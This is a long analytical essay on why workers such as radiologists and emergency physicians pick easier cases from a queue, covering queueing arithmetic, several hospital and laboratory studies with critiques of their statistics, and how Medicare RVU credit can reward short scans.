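Radiologists and patients care about more than reading time. A doctor who moves a scan forward because a surgeon is waiting may lose 16 seconds but save the surgeon an hour. Taking short cases first can also reduce the average wait, even if each reading is slightly slower. Doctors who are paid per reading may also have financial reasons to choose their cases.

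Workers sometimes have information that the system lacks. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* examines packers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, who departed from a computer's packing instructions for 5.8 percent of packages. These departures increased packing time overall, but the researchers distinguish packers who had found a better solution from those who found the instructions hard or unpleasant to follow. In a randomised trial, changing the algorithm to anticipate when packers would switch to a larger box reduced packing time for the targeted packages by 4.5 percent.

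Some deviations may save time even if deviating slows work on average. *What's in a Queue?* suggests that control over the order of jobs may help the best performers work faster. The radiology researchers didn't recommend banning discretion outright. According to Zipkin, they proposed that workers note when they deviate and why they think it helps, so that the organisation can test those ideas and adopt the ones that work.

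### What a slowdown does to the queue

The following figures are hypothetical. In the earlier example of a queue that keeps up with its work, 15 easy items of 2 minutes and one hard item of 20 minutes arrive each hour, for a total of 50 minutes of work. If a reviewer who picks the easy items first took 13 percent longer on every item, easy items would take 2.26 minutes and hard ones 22.6, and the work would fill 56.5 minutes of each hour.

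Cobham's formula, also derived in the lecture notes *The M/G/1 priority system*, gives the new waits. The expected time left on the item in progress rises from 3.83 minutes to 4.89. Easy items take up 56.5 percent of the reviewer's time and all items 94.2 percent, so a hard item waits 4.89 ÷ (0.435 × 0.0583), or about 193 minutes. The table also shows the results for smaller slowdowns.

| Order of work | Slowdown | Easy items wait | Hard items wait | Average over all items |
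|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-in, first-out | none | 23 min | 23 min | 23 min |
| Easy first | none | 7.7 min | 46 min | 10.1 min |
| Easy first | 5% | 8.9 min | 71 min | 12.8 min |
| Easy first | 9% | 10.0 min | 109 min | 16.2 min |
| Easy first | 13% | 11.3 min | 193 min | 22.6 min |

With a 13 percent slowdown, easy-first loses almost all its advantage in average waiting time. Easy items still wait half as long as they would under first-in, first-out, but hard items wait more than three hours. The effect is so large because the reviewer had only 10 spare minutes an hour, and the slowdown leaves 3.5. A 20 percent slowdown would use up all the spare time, and the wait for hard items would grow without limit.

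The result also holds when a queue has more than two kinds of item. *The M/G/1 priority system* gives waiting times for a queue in which items vary widely in length. If items average one minute and the worker is busy 80 percent of the time, the average wait is 4 minutes under first-in, first-out and 1.9 minutes under shortest-first. If choosing made every item take 12.5 percent longer, the worker would be busy 90 percent of the time, and the shortest-first wait would rise to 3.6 minutes.

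Adding 13 percent to the time for every item probably overstates the delay, because an easy-first reviewer usually reaches a hard item when no easy ones are left and has little to choose between. If only the easy items took 13 percent longer, the average wait would be 14 minutes, and hard items would wait 90 minutes. If the delay comes from searching, software that sorted the list in advance would avoid it and keep the average wait at 10 minutes.

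## Emergency physicians choosing patients from a shared waiting room

Emergency physicians often choose patients from a shared pool, so they can leave a patient to a colleague. The best-known study of how they choose, by KC and colleagues, has two versions with different conclusions.

The 2017 working paper concluded that choosing easy patients made doctors more productive in the short term but less productive in the long term. KC and colleagues used six years of data instead of two for the version published in 2020, and found that the short-term gain was misleading. Favoring easy patients was associated with more patients per shift, but with lower throughput after adjusting for the complexity of the work. The title also changed, from "Hurts Long-Term Performance" to "Hurts Performance".

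The published result is the one to rely on. The working paper is still useful for its detailed account of how the researchers measured the doctors' choices, but we can't infer the size of the published effect from its figures.

### What busy doctors picked

The working paper covers more than 90,000 visits to a busy East Coast emergency department over two years. On average, about five doctors were on duty at a time, and they picked up new patients between seeing their current ones.

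For each extra patient already in a doctor's care, the odds that the next pick would be a low-acuity patient rose by 18 percent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the probability rose by less than 18 percent. Suppose a doctor with four patients picks a low-acuity patient 18 percent of the time, matching their overall share. The estimate then implies about 12 percent for a doctor with one patient and 27 percent for a doctor with seven, who would still mostly pick high-acuity patients.

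The estimate stayed between 15 and 19 percent when KC and colleagues added or removed controls. They also argue that patients arrive at random, so the kind of patient who turns up shouldn't depend on how busy one doctor is.

But the patients left waiting are not a random sample of those who arrive. If doctors take urgent patients first, as they should, low-acuity patients pile up during busy periods. Doctors would then have many patients in care and mostly easy ones to choose from, even if none of them preferred easy patients. The researchers reconstructed who was waiting at each pick-up, but they don't list the mix of waiting patients among their controls, which are the number of doctors on duty, the number of patients being treated, the time and date, and the characteristics of the doctor and patient.

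A separate rapid-care area, like the one in the Californian study of queue pooling, could produce the same pattern if its doctors looked after more patients at once.

Low acuity is also an imperfect sign that a case will be easy. In the working paper, its correlation with the time a patient spent in a doctor's care was only −0.13. With the other summary figures, this implies that low-acuity patients stayed about 50 minutes less on average, roughly a quarter less than the rest. (The gap is larger in the paper's model, which adjusts for age and other differences.) Stays varied so much, with a standard deviation of 2.6 hours, that many low-acuity patients must have stayed longer than high-acuity ones. A doctor could probably identify quick cases better by reading the reason for the visit, so the study may have missed some cherry-picking.

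### Did easy picks get more done?

The working paper found that low-acuity patients left sooner and counted this as a short-term productivity gain. The finding is nearly true by definition, because patients who need less care usually leave sooner.

KC and colleagues suggest that picking easier work could explain some of the speed-up that earlier research found under heavier workloads. Their own model gives some support to this. With the kind of patient held constant, an extra patient in a doctor's care barely changed how long high-acuity patients stayed, and low-acuity patients stayed about 6 percent longer. Busy doctors may still have been working harder, since they were dividing their time among more patients.

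An invented example shows how the published study could find that doctors treated more patients but did less work. Suppose a hard patient takes one unit of work and an easy patient takes half a unit. A doctor who treats eight hard patients and two easy ones in a shift sees ten patients and does nine units of work. Another who treats five hard patients and six easy ones sees eleven patients but does only eight units. The second doctor has a higher patient count but lower complexity-adjusted throughput.

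The result depends on the weights. If an easy patient actually takes three-quarters as much work as a hard one, both doctors have done 9.5 units. An adjustment that gives easy patients too little credit will make the doctors who treat them look unproductive.

If the weights are right, something besides the mix of patients must be lowering output. In the earlier example of an overloaded queue, the easy-first reviewer finished more items but did as much work as the other reviewer. Time spent searching is one possible cause, given what happened to the radiologists who read cases out of turn, but KC and colleagues point out that choosing a hard patient from a shared queue may take as much searching as choosing an easy one. Another possibility is that every patient brings some fixed work, such as an introduction and a set of notes, so eleven patients take more effort than their complexity alone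 would require. Tired doctors may also pick easier patients and get less done.

In both versions, picking easy patients did have the advantage of making doctors' service times less variable. A doctor already looking after six patients may reasonably not want a seventh who could take all afternoon.

Other research confirms that raw patient counts are misleading. *Harder, Better, Faster, Stronger?* analysed 178,037 cases seen by 46 trainee emergency physicians at one hospital. For every 50 percent increase in a trainee's odds of treating a highly complex patient, the trainee saw 7.4 percent fewer patients per hour. Going from two complex patients in every three to three in every four is an increase of that size. The study doesn't show whether trainees chose their patients or ended up with them, but ranking these trainees by patients per hour would penalise those who treated the most complex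 patients.

### Were the easy pickers slower?

The working paper's long-term result comes from comparing doctors with one another. KC and colleagues estimated how strongly each doctor shifted towards easy patients as workload rose, then split the doctors at the median. Doctors above the median took 5.6 percent longer per patient than those below it, after adjustment for acuity and other characteristics. They also generated 0.29 fewer relative value units (RVUs) per patient, about 6 percent of the average.

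"Long-term" is a confusing name for this comparison, because both groups worked during the same two years and the analysis doesn't follow individual doctors to see whether habitually picking easy patients makes them slower. Being slow could instead lead doctors to pick easy patients. A slow doctor may feel stretched with four patients when a faster colleague doesn't, and so start looking for easy ones sooner.

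It's also unclear how different the groups were. In the model's baseline, each extra patient in care raises the chance of an easy pick by 2.1 percentage points, and the median doctor's own figure is −2.1. If the individual figures are differences from the baseline, as they usually are in such models, the median doctor was no more likely to pick easy patients when busier. This is hard to reconcile with the 18 percent estimate, unless the doctors who did pick more easy patients when busier handled a large share of the patients.

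The 5.6 percent figure is probably less certain than it looks. Its standard error, which measures how much an estimate might vary by chance, is only half a percentage point. But the 93,675 visits in the analysis aren't all separate pieces of evidence, because the comparison is between two groups of doctors, and patients of the same doctor tend to have similar stays. In the model of short-term effects, which uses the same number of visits, the standard error for low acuity is about ten times larger than in this one. The models differ in other ways, so this is a rough guide, but if the error on the 5.6 percent were also ten times larger, chance could easily explain the result.

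The easy pickers' patients stayed longer, even though they generated less credit. This is some evidence of a real difference, because if those patients had just been easier in ways that acuity doesn't capture, they should have left sooner.

KC and colleagues call their long-term measure "somewhat coarse", suggest a longer field experiment, and note that they studied only one hospital. The published version also uses data from one metropolitan hospital, covering six years, according to the Kenan Institute at the University of North Carolina, where one of the researchers is a professor. The institute says the study is about which non-urgent patients doctors take first from a full waiting room. If so, doctors who prefer easy patients aren't necessarily leaving emergencies to wait.

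### Differences between doctors

A study at a second hospital tests more cleanly whether doctors choose different patients. *Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients* (Chang and Obermeyer, 2020) analysed 294,915 visits handled by 62 physicians at a large academic emergency department between 2010 and 2015. The NEJM Journal Watch summary mentioned earlier describes this study.

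The department didn't sort patients into areas by severity or complaint, and it assigned physicians to areas at random. So a physician couldn't end up with easy patients just by working in the rapid-care area. The physicians also had no financial incentive to choose particular patients.

After adjusting for the time, day and month of each visit, Chang and Obermeyer still found differences between physicians, though most were small. Patients' average age was 49.7 for the fifth of physicians with the oldest patients and 47.9 for the fifth with the youngest. The fifth with the most urgent patients had 1.3 times the odds of seeing someone in the top two urgency levels, compared with the fifth with the least urgent. Physicians also differed in how often they saw certain complaints, including chest pain, dizziness and vaginal bleeding. Neither the physician's sex nor years of experience explained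 the differences.

Between midnight and 7 am, only one physician was on duty and had to see everyone. If choosing patients causes the differences between physicians, those differences should shrink at night. None of them was statistically significant during those hours. Chang and Obermeyer write that the variation was eliminated, but their figures don't support a claim that strong, because only 40,925 patients arrived during those hours.

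The study's F statistic measures how much patients differ from one physician to another. It is close to 1 when the differences are no larger than expected by chance. Real differences raise it above 1 by an amount roughly proportional to the number of patients per physician. There were about a sixth as many visits overnight as during the rest of the day, so the excess over 1 should be about a sixth as large overnight, even if physicians' patients differed just as much. The table compares this rough prediction with the results.

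| Patient characteristic | F, 7 am to midnight | F expected overnight if nothing changed | F found overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Urgency score | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Other illnesses | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Only the urgency result is lower than expected given the smaller sample, and chance could explain the gap. The overnight results are consistent with choice, but they would look much the same if choice made no difference. Chang and Obermeyer acknowledge that having one solo shift a day limited the test. The random assignment to areas is better evidence for choice because it removes the most obvious alternative explanation for the daytime differences.

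### What selection does to a ranking

Hospitals often compare physicians by how much care they provide, and a physician who chooses sicker patients will look expensive. Chang and Obermeyer tried to remove this effect. For example, if a physician's patients were a year older than expected, the researchers subtracted a year from each patient's age and estimated the charges again. After the correction, 48 of the 62 physicians moved to a different fifth of the ranking. Nine of the 12 in the most expensive fifth moved down.

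The correction moved the average physician 29 percentile places. Shuffling the physicians at random would have moved the average physician 33 places and put about 50 of the 62 in a different fifth of the ranking. So the corrected ranking has little in common with the original, which is surprising because the study attributes only 22 percent of reported charges to physicians' preferences.

One explanation is that the physicians' average charges were close together, so small corrections moved physicians a long way in the ranking. Another is that the method estimates the corrected charges from patients' characteristics, which may remove some of the effect of each physician's own habits as well as the effect of selection. The reclassification of 48 physicians is good evidence that such rankings are fragile, but it doesn't show that selection caused most of the differences in the original ranking.

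### Late in the shift

Physicians in the same study also saw different kinds of patients as their shifts went on. The first five patients had an average age of 49.7, compared with 44.6 from the 21st patient onwards. Later patients had fewer other illnesses and about half the odds of being in the top two levels of urgency. Physicians tended to see people with vague problems such as fainting or weakness early in the shift, and more skin problems and cuts later.

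Some of this difference may arise because Chang and Obermeyer grouped patients by the order in which a physician saw them, not by the time left in the shift. Physicians saw an average of 19 patients per shift, so only the busier shifts had a 21st patient. A physician is more likely to see that many when the patients are easy. The last group therefore over-represents easy shifts, and the change within a typical shift is probably smaller. Comparing early and late patients within the same shifts would avoid this.

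The pattern also makes the working paper's finding about workload harder to interpret. At the hospital Chan studied, physicians usually started a shift with about two patients. If physicians everywhere start with few patients and see the sickest people first, they will pick harder cases when their workload is light, even if workload doesn't affect their choices. KC and colleagues adjusted for the time of day but don't list the time since the shift began among their controls, so some of their 18 percent could reflect the stage of the shift.

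Chan studied how physicians accepted new patients as the end of a shift approached, using data from 23,990 shifts. Because the shifts lasted from 7 to 12 hours and ended at different times, Chan could separate the effect of an approaching finish from the effects of tiredness and the time of day. Physicians accepted at most two or three new patients an hour, and almost none in their last two or three hours. When a colleague was due to take over, the drop began in the hour before the colleague arrived.

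The few patients they accepted were only slightly healthier. Based on what physicians could see before accepting them, patients taken in the last hour should have had stays about 5 percent shorter than usual, but their actual stays were about 45 percent shorter. Adding details that physicians usually learned only after accepting a patient, such as the full diagnosis, made essentially no difference to this prediction, so physicians don't seem to have been spotting easy patients from signs that weren't in the data.

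In some shifts, no colleague took over and the triage nurse decided which patients the physician got. The trend towards healthier patients was slightly stronger in those shifts than in shifts where physicians divided the patients among themselves. Some of the physicians' apparent preferences late in a shift may therefore reflect the nurse's choices.

### Avoiding handovers

Chang and Obermeyer suggest that physicians might take simpler patients at the end of a shift because they are tired, want to leave on time, or want to make the handover to the next physician easier. An easier handover could be good for patients.

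A physician might have 90 minutes left in a shift and a colleague due in half an hour. One waiting patient needs a cut stitched, and another has abdominal pain that may take five hours to investigate. A physician who takes the second patient may have to stay more than three hours late, rush, or hand the patient over partway through. If the physician stitches the cut instead, the patient with abdominal pain may wait half an hour for the colleague but then have the same physician throughout. If that wait is safe, a sensible manager might choose the same order.

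Chan's results suggest that rushing makes care more expensive. Patients accepted in the last hour of a shift received 1.4 more tests and treatments than the average of 13.5. Their admission rate was 5.7 percentage points above the average of 27 percent, and their care cost about a fifth more. Physicians seem to have ordered tests and admitted patients instead of taking the time to observe them. These increases didn't appear in shifts that overlapped with a colleague's by at least two hours, which gave physicians more time to wind down.

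Chan then simulated requiring physicians to accept more patients late in the shift. Making a physician stay one extra hour added about $5,500 in hospital spending per shift, far more than the hospital would save on the physician's time. The existing pattern, in which physicians took hardly any new patients near the end, came close to the lowest total cost. Chan assumed in the simulation that rushed care costs more but doesn't harm anyone. He found no significant effect on deaths or return visits, although deaths were rare and return visits could not be predicted precisely from the data.

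The simulation strongly supports giving physicians fewer patients late in a shift, but its support for letting them pick easy ones is weaker, because it changed how many patients they received, not which ones. If a physician has time for one more patient, a short case may still be the best choice, but that depends on how long the other patients can safely wait and when the next physician arrives.

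Avoiding handovers also can't easily explain why some physicians consistently saw younger or less urgent patients than their colleagues. Every physician's shift ends, and Chang and Obermeyer adjusted for the hour and day when patients arrived. A preference for certain kinds of patient is a simpler explanation, though some physicians might dislike handovers more than others.

Late selection may have been small at Chan's hospital partly because colleagues would have noticed. The department had no formal rule against choosing easier patients, but physicians working in the same area had strong norms against it and could probably all see the same list. They also had a financial incentive to be productive, since a 10 percent bonus depended partly on RVUs per hour. Selection could be greater in departments where norms are weaker or physicians can't see which patients their colleagues skip.

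## Why people under load choose easier work

A physician who already has seven patients may choose someone with a sprained ankle next because they are tired, want the satisfaction of finishing something, or have worked out that taking a short case will help waiting patients most. A manager who wants to change this behaviour needs to know which reason applies, because a longer break won't do much about a physician who is deliberately trying to shorten the queue.

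### Four possible motives

Workers may choose easy items to save effort. People treat mental effort as something to avoid, and Rusou, Amar and Ayal (2020), in *The psychology of task management*, cite an experiment in which participants preferred less demanding work even when they thought it would make the session longer. If saving effort is the motive, people should pick easy items more often as they tire, and should prefer an easy item even if it takes as long as a demanding one.

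Finishing a task may also feel good in itself. KC and colleagues suggest that busy people are more anxious and so want that feeling more. If so, workers should care more about how long a case takes than how hard it is, and a hard case should become more attractive if it is split into several short parts that they can finish one at a time.

A sense of progress can also draw people to easier work, but it depends on how much work is left. KC and colleagues cite a coffee-shop study in which customers given a 12-stamp card with two stamps already on it filled it faster than customers given an empty 10-stamp card, though both groups needed ten more stamps. A worker who wants progress would be expected to care about the number of items on the list, and to pick easy ones more often when the list is visibly growing.

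Finally, the worker may be trying to cut waiting times by taking the shortest task first. A worker with this motive should choose tasks by expected time, make exceptions for urgent cases, and have no reason to favor short ones when nobody is waiting.

An easy patient often satisfies all four motives at once, so it's hard to tell from hospital records which motive led to the choice. Researchers can separate the motives in experiments by removing some of them.

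Rusou and colleagues designed a game in which players had 15 minutes to look up apartment prices, with nobody waiting on them. Players could choose from 15 small tasks, each worth 1 point for finding 3 pieces of data, and 15 large ones, each worth 4 points for finding 9. The large tasks therefore earned a third more points per piece of data. Players who scored low on a test of rational thinking still tended to start with small tasks and stick with them, and they did worse overall.

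Choosing small tasks may not have been a mistake for every player. In a pilot, the slowest participants finished either four small tasks or one large one, worth 4 points either way. The fastest finished either 15 small tasks, worth 15 points, or six large ones, worth 24. Players near the end of their 15 minutes also had good reason to choose a task they could still finish.

### What the laboratory studies found

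In a working paper, KC and colleagues report three experiments on whether load itself makes people choose easier work. In the first, 50 students rated checking whether a string of digits contained a 4 as easier than typing sentences or doing arithmetic. The researchers then asked half of them to imagine being very busy, and 13 of those 25 chose the easy task, compared with 6 of the other 25. In the second, 88 students chose between the digit task and typing, and 81 percent of the "busy" group chose the digit task, compared with 60 percent of the rest.

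Imagining a busy day is a weak test because students may simply act as they think a busy person would. The main experiment gave 232 participants real work. They spent three minutes typing out a page of text from a picture turned sideways, and about half of them, the high-load group, also had to count how often five words came up in a song. Everyone then chose between two versions of a word-building task, one that most people supposedly found difficult and one that most found easy. In the high-load group, 14.4 percent chose the difficult version, compared with 38.8 percent of the low-load group.

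This large difference is hard to explain by waiting times, since nobody was waiting. The descriptions mentioned only difficulty, so participants had no particular reason to think they would finish the easy version sooner. The most natural explanation seems to be that they wanted to save effort.

In the working paper, KC and colleagues give a different explanation. Before the choice, participants rated how good they felt about completing the typing and how much progress they were making. The researchers expected the high-load group to feel that they had accomplished more, and to choose the easy version to keep that feeling going, but that group felt less good and reported less progress. They still attribute the choice to good feelings, because these were statistically linked to it, but found no support for progress as an explanation.

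But the direction of the link doesn't fit that explanation well. Each extra point of good feeling about the typing, on a seven-point scale, raised the odds of choosing the *difficult* version by about 22 percent, so people who felt worse were more likely to choose the easier one. Good feelings also explained little of the effect of workload. Including them in the model reduced the workload coefficient from 1.33 to 1.16, about an eighth.

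In the published version, KC and colleagues instead attribute the laboratory result to fatigue and a sense of progress. The working paper doesn't describe any question about fatigue, so the published result probably comes from a new or extended experiment. The working paper also found no support for progress as an explanation. I would therefore put more weight on the finding that load shifts people towards easier work than on either version's explanation for it.

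### Who collected the laboratory data

These experiments warrant caution for a separate reason. One of the four authors, Francesca Gino, was a professor at Harvard Business School until Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025. *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (Carapezza, 2025) reports that an internal investigation had found that Gino's research on lying and cheating relied on falsified data. Gino denies the allegations.

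Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, reports that a judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's claims in November 2026, but emphasised that the ruling didn't determine whether Gino had committed misconduct. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, report that Gino has asked the judge to reconsider her breach of contract claim and that Harvard's defamation counterclaim is pending. The paper on task selection, which appeared in Management Science, isn't one of the papers at issue, which date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020.

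Many Co-Authors, a website that collects information about where the data in Gino's papers came from, invited all 143 of Gino's co-authors to answer questions about each study they had worked on. For this paper, KC, Kouchaki and Staats all answered that Gino was involved in collecting the laboratory data but not the hospital data. None of the three had ever had access to the raw laboratory data. Two weren't sure whether they had what they would need to reproduce the published result, and the third didn't have it. Staats added in 2023 that Gino had been responsible for both collecting and analysing the laboratory data. The website publishes these answers without checking them.

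Three of the four authors can't vouch for the laboratory data. None of this shows that anything is wrong with the data, but the result needs support from researchers who collected their own. The emergency department findings don't have this problem.

### An experiment with grocery orders

*What's in a Queue?* (July 2026), by Evgeny Kagan of Johns Hopkins University, provides some independent evidence. Kagan recruited 620 people online to fill virtual grocery orders of 1, 3 or 10 items from a catalogue of 29 products. Each person had their own list, which showed the size of every order, and completed 42 orders over four main rounds. In each round, 9 or 12 orders arrived in the first 80 seconds.

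Participants earned 5 cents per order, whatever its size, and couldn't leave until they had filled them all. Picking a small order first therefore didn't save any work or raise their total pay. In two of the rounds, they had to redo any order that contained a mistake, so Kagan could measure speed at constant quality. In the other two, they didn't have to redo a medium or large order with only one mistake, so Kagan could measure care.

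Kagan varied who set the order of work, what that order was, and whether people could see their queue:

| Order of work | People | Seconds per order | Orders with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 100 | 19.8 | 11.3% |
| Own choice of rule, fixed before each round | 111 | 20.6 | 11.3% |
| Free choice (repeat) | 101 | 18.6 | 11.4% |
| Imposed first-in, first-out | 107 | 19.2 | 11.1% |
| Imposed easy-first | 101 | 18.9 | 7.9% |
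| Imposed first-in, first-out, queue hidden | 100 | 20.8 | 10.4% |

The only clear difference is the lower error rate when Kagan imposed easy-first order. The best rows to compare are the repeat of free choice and the two imposed orders with a visible queue, because Kagan randomly assigned people to those three conditions.

### When people picked the easy order

In the first free-choice experiment, people were most likely to cherry-pick just after a new order arrived. They did so about 28 percent of the time within 30 seconds of an arrival and 11 percent once a minute had passed. After adjustment for queue length and other factors, the odds of cherry-picking fell by about 16 percent with each doubling of the time since the last arrival. When Kagan compared each person only with themselves, the drop was about half as large.

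This fits the progress motive, since a new arrival makes the list longer. But every order arrived in the first 80 seconds of a round that lasted several minutes, so anyone who hadn't seen an arrival for a minute was well into the round. People may cherry-pick less at that stage for other reasons, such as having less to gain from reordering the remaining work. The experiment can't fully separate the progress motive from these other explanations.

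Tiredness doesn't explain the results well. Cherry-picking fell from 32 percent in the first round to 21 percent in the fourth, when people should have been more tired. However, half an hour of grocery orders is much less tiring than a hospital shift.

When people had to commit to a rule before each round, they still chose easy-first 44 percent of the time, so the preference was not just a reaction to pressure. This share hardly changed from one round to the next. About 23 percent of people chose easy-first in every round, and 34 percent never did.

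Because there was no work to avoid and no real customers were waiting, the best remaining explanations seem to be the pleasure of finishing and the wish to clear the list. Personality tests offer a little support for the second. People who liked structure in their lives cherry-picked somewhat more (a correlation of 0.21), perhaps because a messy list bothered them. But none of the other traits tested predicted cherry-picking, so this result could be due to chance.

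People in the experiment filled orders nearly 5 seconds faster within 10 seconds of an arrival than after a minute without one, even after adjustment for order size. KC and colleagues suggest that easier picks could explain why busy workers seem to speed up, but at least in this experiment, people were in fact working faster.

### Why cherry-picking didn't slow them down

Kagan found no detectable link between cherry-picking and speed, but the radiologists took about 9 percent longer on cases they read out of turn. The two results conflict less than they seem to.

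Kagan compared each person's cherry-picked orders with their other orders and estimated that the cherry-picked ones took 0.7 seconds less. The standard error was 2.8 seconds, so the data are compatible with anything from about 6 seconds faster to 5 seconds slower. The experiment was far smaller than the radiology study and can't rule out a 9 percent slowdown, which would be less than 2 seconds on a 20-second order.

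The raw figures show a similar slowdown, but it disappears in models that adjust for the round and the mix of orders. Medium orders took 24.4 seconds when people had cherry-picked them and 22.2 seconds otherwise, a gap of 10 percent. However, people cherry-picked most in the first round, when they were still slow at everything.

Kagan's better evidence is a direct measure of search time. People who cherry-picked a lot spent 23.7 seconds per round looking at the list of orders, compared with 22.4 seconds for the rest, a difference of about a tenth of a second per order. Kagan argues that searching took so little extra time because the list showed the size of each order, whereas a radiologist has to open a case and look at the images to judge how hard it is. If so, the radiologists' slowdown should shrink when the list shows how long each case is likely to take. But radiologists can presumably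 guess a good deal from the type of scan, so I doubt this explains the whole difference.

### Careless people or a bad order?

People made errors in 17 percent of the medium orders they cherry-picked and 9 percent of those they took in turn. Kagan attributes this gap to the kind of person who cherry-picks, because it mostly disappears when each person's cherry-picked orders are compared with the ones they took in turn. In a practice round with a fixed sequence, the people who later cherry-picked most needed more attempts to get orders right, though they were no slower.

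I'm less sure about this than Kagan is. In the within-person comparison, the estimated effect of cherry-picking is 1.9 percentage points with a standard error of 4.3 points, so the effect could still be substantial. And in the repeat of the free-choice experiment, the correlation between how often people cherry-picked and how many errors they made was close to zero. If careless people are drawn to easy orders, a correlation should have appeared there too.

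Kagan's claim that people who like risk prefer to do easy work first has a similar problem. Of the 50 people who cherry-picked most in the repeat, 19 made many errors and liked risk more than average, while the other 31 made few errors and liked it less than average. Together, the 50 were slightly more cautious than everyone else, so liking risk seems to go with making errors rather than with cherry-picking.

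The imposed orders are a stronger test of whether easy-first is harmful in itself, because people didn't choose them. Easy-first reduced errors by about 3 percentage points compared with either free choice or first-in, first-out. Weaker workers benefited most, with a reduction of about 5 points for someone at the 10th percentile of ability. Kagan suggests that the gradual increase in difficulty helped them. The improvement appeared in every round, so it wasn't only due to learning the task.

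Requiring workers to take cases first-in, first-out made no difference to average speed, but the most able workers slowed down and the weakest may have sped up a little.

### Weighing several features at once

In all four motives, the worker is looking for ease. Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed a model of how overloaded people choose their next task, in which ease is only one attraction alongside the task's priority, how noticeable it is (salience) and how interesting it is (engagement).

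*Modeling Task Scheduling Decisions of Emergency Department Physicians* (Barg-Walkow, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) tested a version that gives these features equal weight against a simpler rule that uses priority alone.

In an invented example, a physician can either reassess a patient with worsening abdominal pain or stitch a cut. The reassessment has a higher priority, but it is difficult, tedious and easy to forget. The cut is easy, fairly interesting and right in front of the physician. A physician who goes by priority alone reassesses the patient. One who gives each feature one point stitches the cut, which wins by three to one. That choice looks like cherry-picking, but ease was only one of the three features that favoured the cut.

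In one study, emergency physicians with two levels of experience ranked ten sets of three tasks. Weighting all factors equally best matched the rankings of the less experienced physicians, while using priority alone best matched those of the more experienced. This suggests that physicians learn to ignore the other factors. The study doesn't show how load affects their choices, because every set had three tasks.

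In the radiology study, doctors departed from the assigned order more often as they gained experience, though not always to choose easier cases. The study therefore gives less reason to think that experience stops cherry-picking.

### Why rankings and real choices may differ

Physicians can rank a difficult task first without then having to do it. They also know that ranking by priority is the right answer, and experienced physicians may know this best. The rankings could therefore reflect how well physicians have learned the rule rather than how closely they follow it at the end of a long shift.

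The choice in the exercise also differed from the one physicians face in an emergency department. The researchers had already decided how the tasks differed in priority and difficulty, but a physician has to guess this from a few details on a screen while looking after other patients. A physician can also take one patient from a shared pool and leave the others to colleagues, whereas participants in the exercise had to rank all three tasks.

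Observed choices can also mislead, because they depend on which patients are still waiting. A ranking exercise avoids this by giving everyone the same options.

Kagan's results suggest that people cherry-pick less than they say they would. People who had to choose a rule in advance did about 45 percent of their medium orders under easy-first, while those who could choose as they went cherry-picked only 27 percent of theirs. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a person who commits to easy-first has to follow it for the whole round. Still, some people who like the idea of doing easy work first seem not to bother when they have to make the choice each time.

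## Pay and targets that make easy items worth more

A radiologist who earns a fee per scan and reads from a shared pool can earn more by leaving the long scans to others and reading short ones that pay the same. Kagan's participants couldn't raise their pay by picking small grocery orders, because they had to fill every order.

### How a scan gets its credit

In the United States, the credit for reading a scan usually comes from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, assigns each medical service relative value units (RVUs) for the doctor's work, the costs of running a practice and malpractice insurance. CMS adjusts the total for local costs and multiplies it by a dollar amount called the conversion factor, according to its *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed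 Rule* (2026). In *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors*, Blake (2026) reports that this factor will fall from about $33.40 to $32.63 for most doctors in 2027.

Suppose two scans each earn one total RVU, but one takes 3 minutes to read and the other takes 30. At the 2027 rate, reading the short scans brings in about $653 an hour and reading the long ones about $65. The radiologist may receive only part of that money, but the ratio is still ten to one. A salaried radiologist whose department ranks people by RVUs per shift also earns ten times as many RVUs per hour from the short scans.

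A scan with a lower fee can be more attractive if it takes less time. If one scan earns 1.5 RVUs in 15 minutes and another earns 0.6 in 3 minutes, the first pays two and a half times as much per scan but half as much per minute. Someone trying to earn the most in a shift would choose the second.

Across-the-board changes to Medicare's rates don't affect this choice. A lower conversion factor cuts the pay for every scan by the same percentage. Most of the "efficiency adjustment" described in the American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025) does the same. The adjustment took 2.5 percent off the work RVUs of nearly all services that doctors don't bill by time, and CMS will calculate a new one every three years.

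### Why credit and time drift apart

RVUs are supposed to reflect the time and effort that a service takes. CMS relies on a committee of the American Medical Association, the main US doctors' organisation, to recommend their values. Skopec and Berenson (2025) describe the process in *Why the Medicare physician fee schedule misvalues fee levels*. Medical specialty societies, which appoint 22 of the committee's 32 members, ask doctors who perform the service to estimate how long it takes and how much work it involves compared with a similar service. The committee then votes on a value. Since 2010, CMS has accepted 85 percent of its recommendations on work.

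The doctors who answer these surveys know that their answers affect their income. The association says the committee's members act as impartial experts, but Skopec and Berenson cite measured times that are much shorter than the committee's figures. The committee allows 6 minutes for interpreting an electrocardiogram, which one study found typically took doctors under 15 seconds. It allows about 65 minutes for a colonoscopy, which typically takes 30. CMS now says that the surveys have low response rates and that their results differ significantly from other data.

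Inflated times encourage cherry-picking only when they are inflated more for some items in a queue than for others. If the committee doubled the true time for every scan, a radiologist would earn the same per minute from each. The gap between electrocardiograms and colonoscopies is therefore a poor guide to cherry-picking, since hardly anyone chooses between the two from one queue. But Skopec and Berenson say that inflated times are especially common for minor procedures and for interpreting tests and images, which suggests that the credit for scans is also uneven.

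The two CT scans in the opening scene pay the same because they are the same kind of scan. Even if CMS corrected the average time for that kind of scan, the normal one would still pay ten times as much per minute as the other.

### Remote radiologists and the scans that ran late

The largest study of pay and cherry-picking is *Negative externality on service level across priority classes* (Lagzi, Quiroga and colleagues, 2023), which covers the platform for remote radiologists described earlier. According to Radiology Business, the data run from 2014 to 2017 and contain more than 2.1 million scans of 251 types from 62 hospitals. A group of 115 radiologists read the scans, averaging about 18,000 each.

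Hospital radiologists usually earn a salary, but remote ones often earn a fee for each scan, however long it takes. According to West Virginia University, these radiologists also typically have an annual productivity target and get a bonus for exceeding it.

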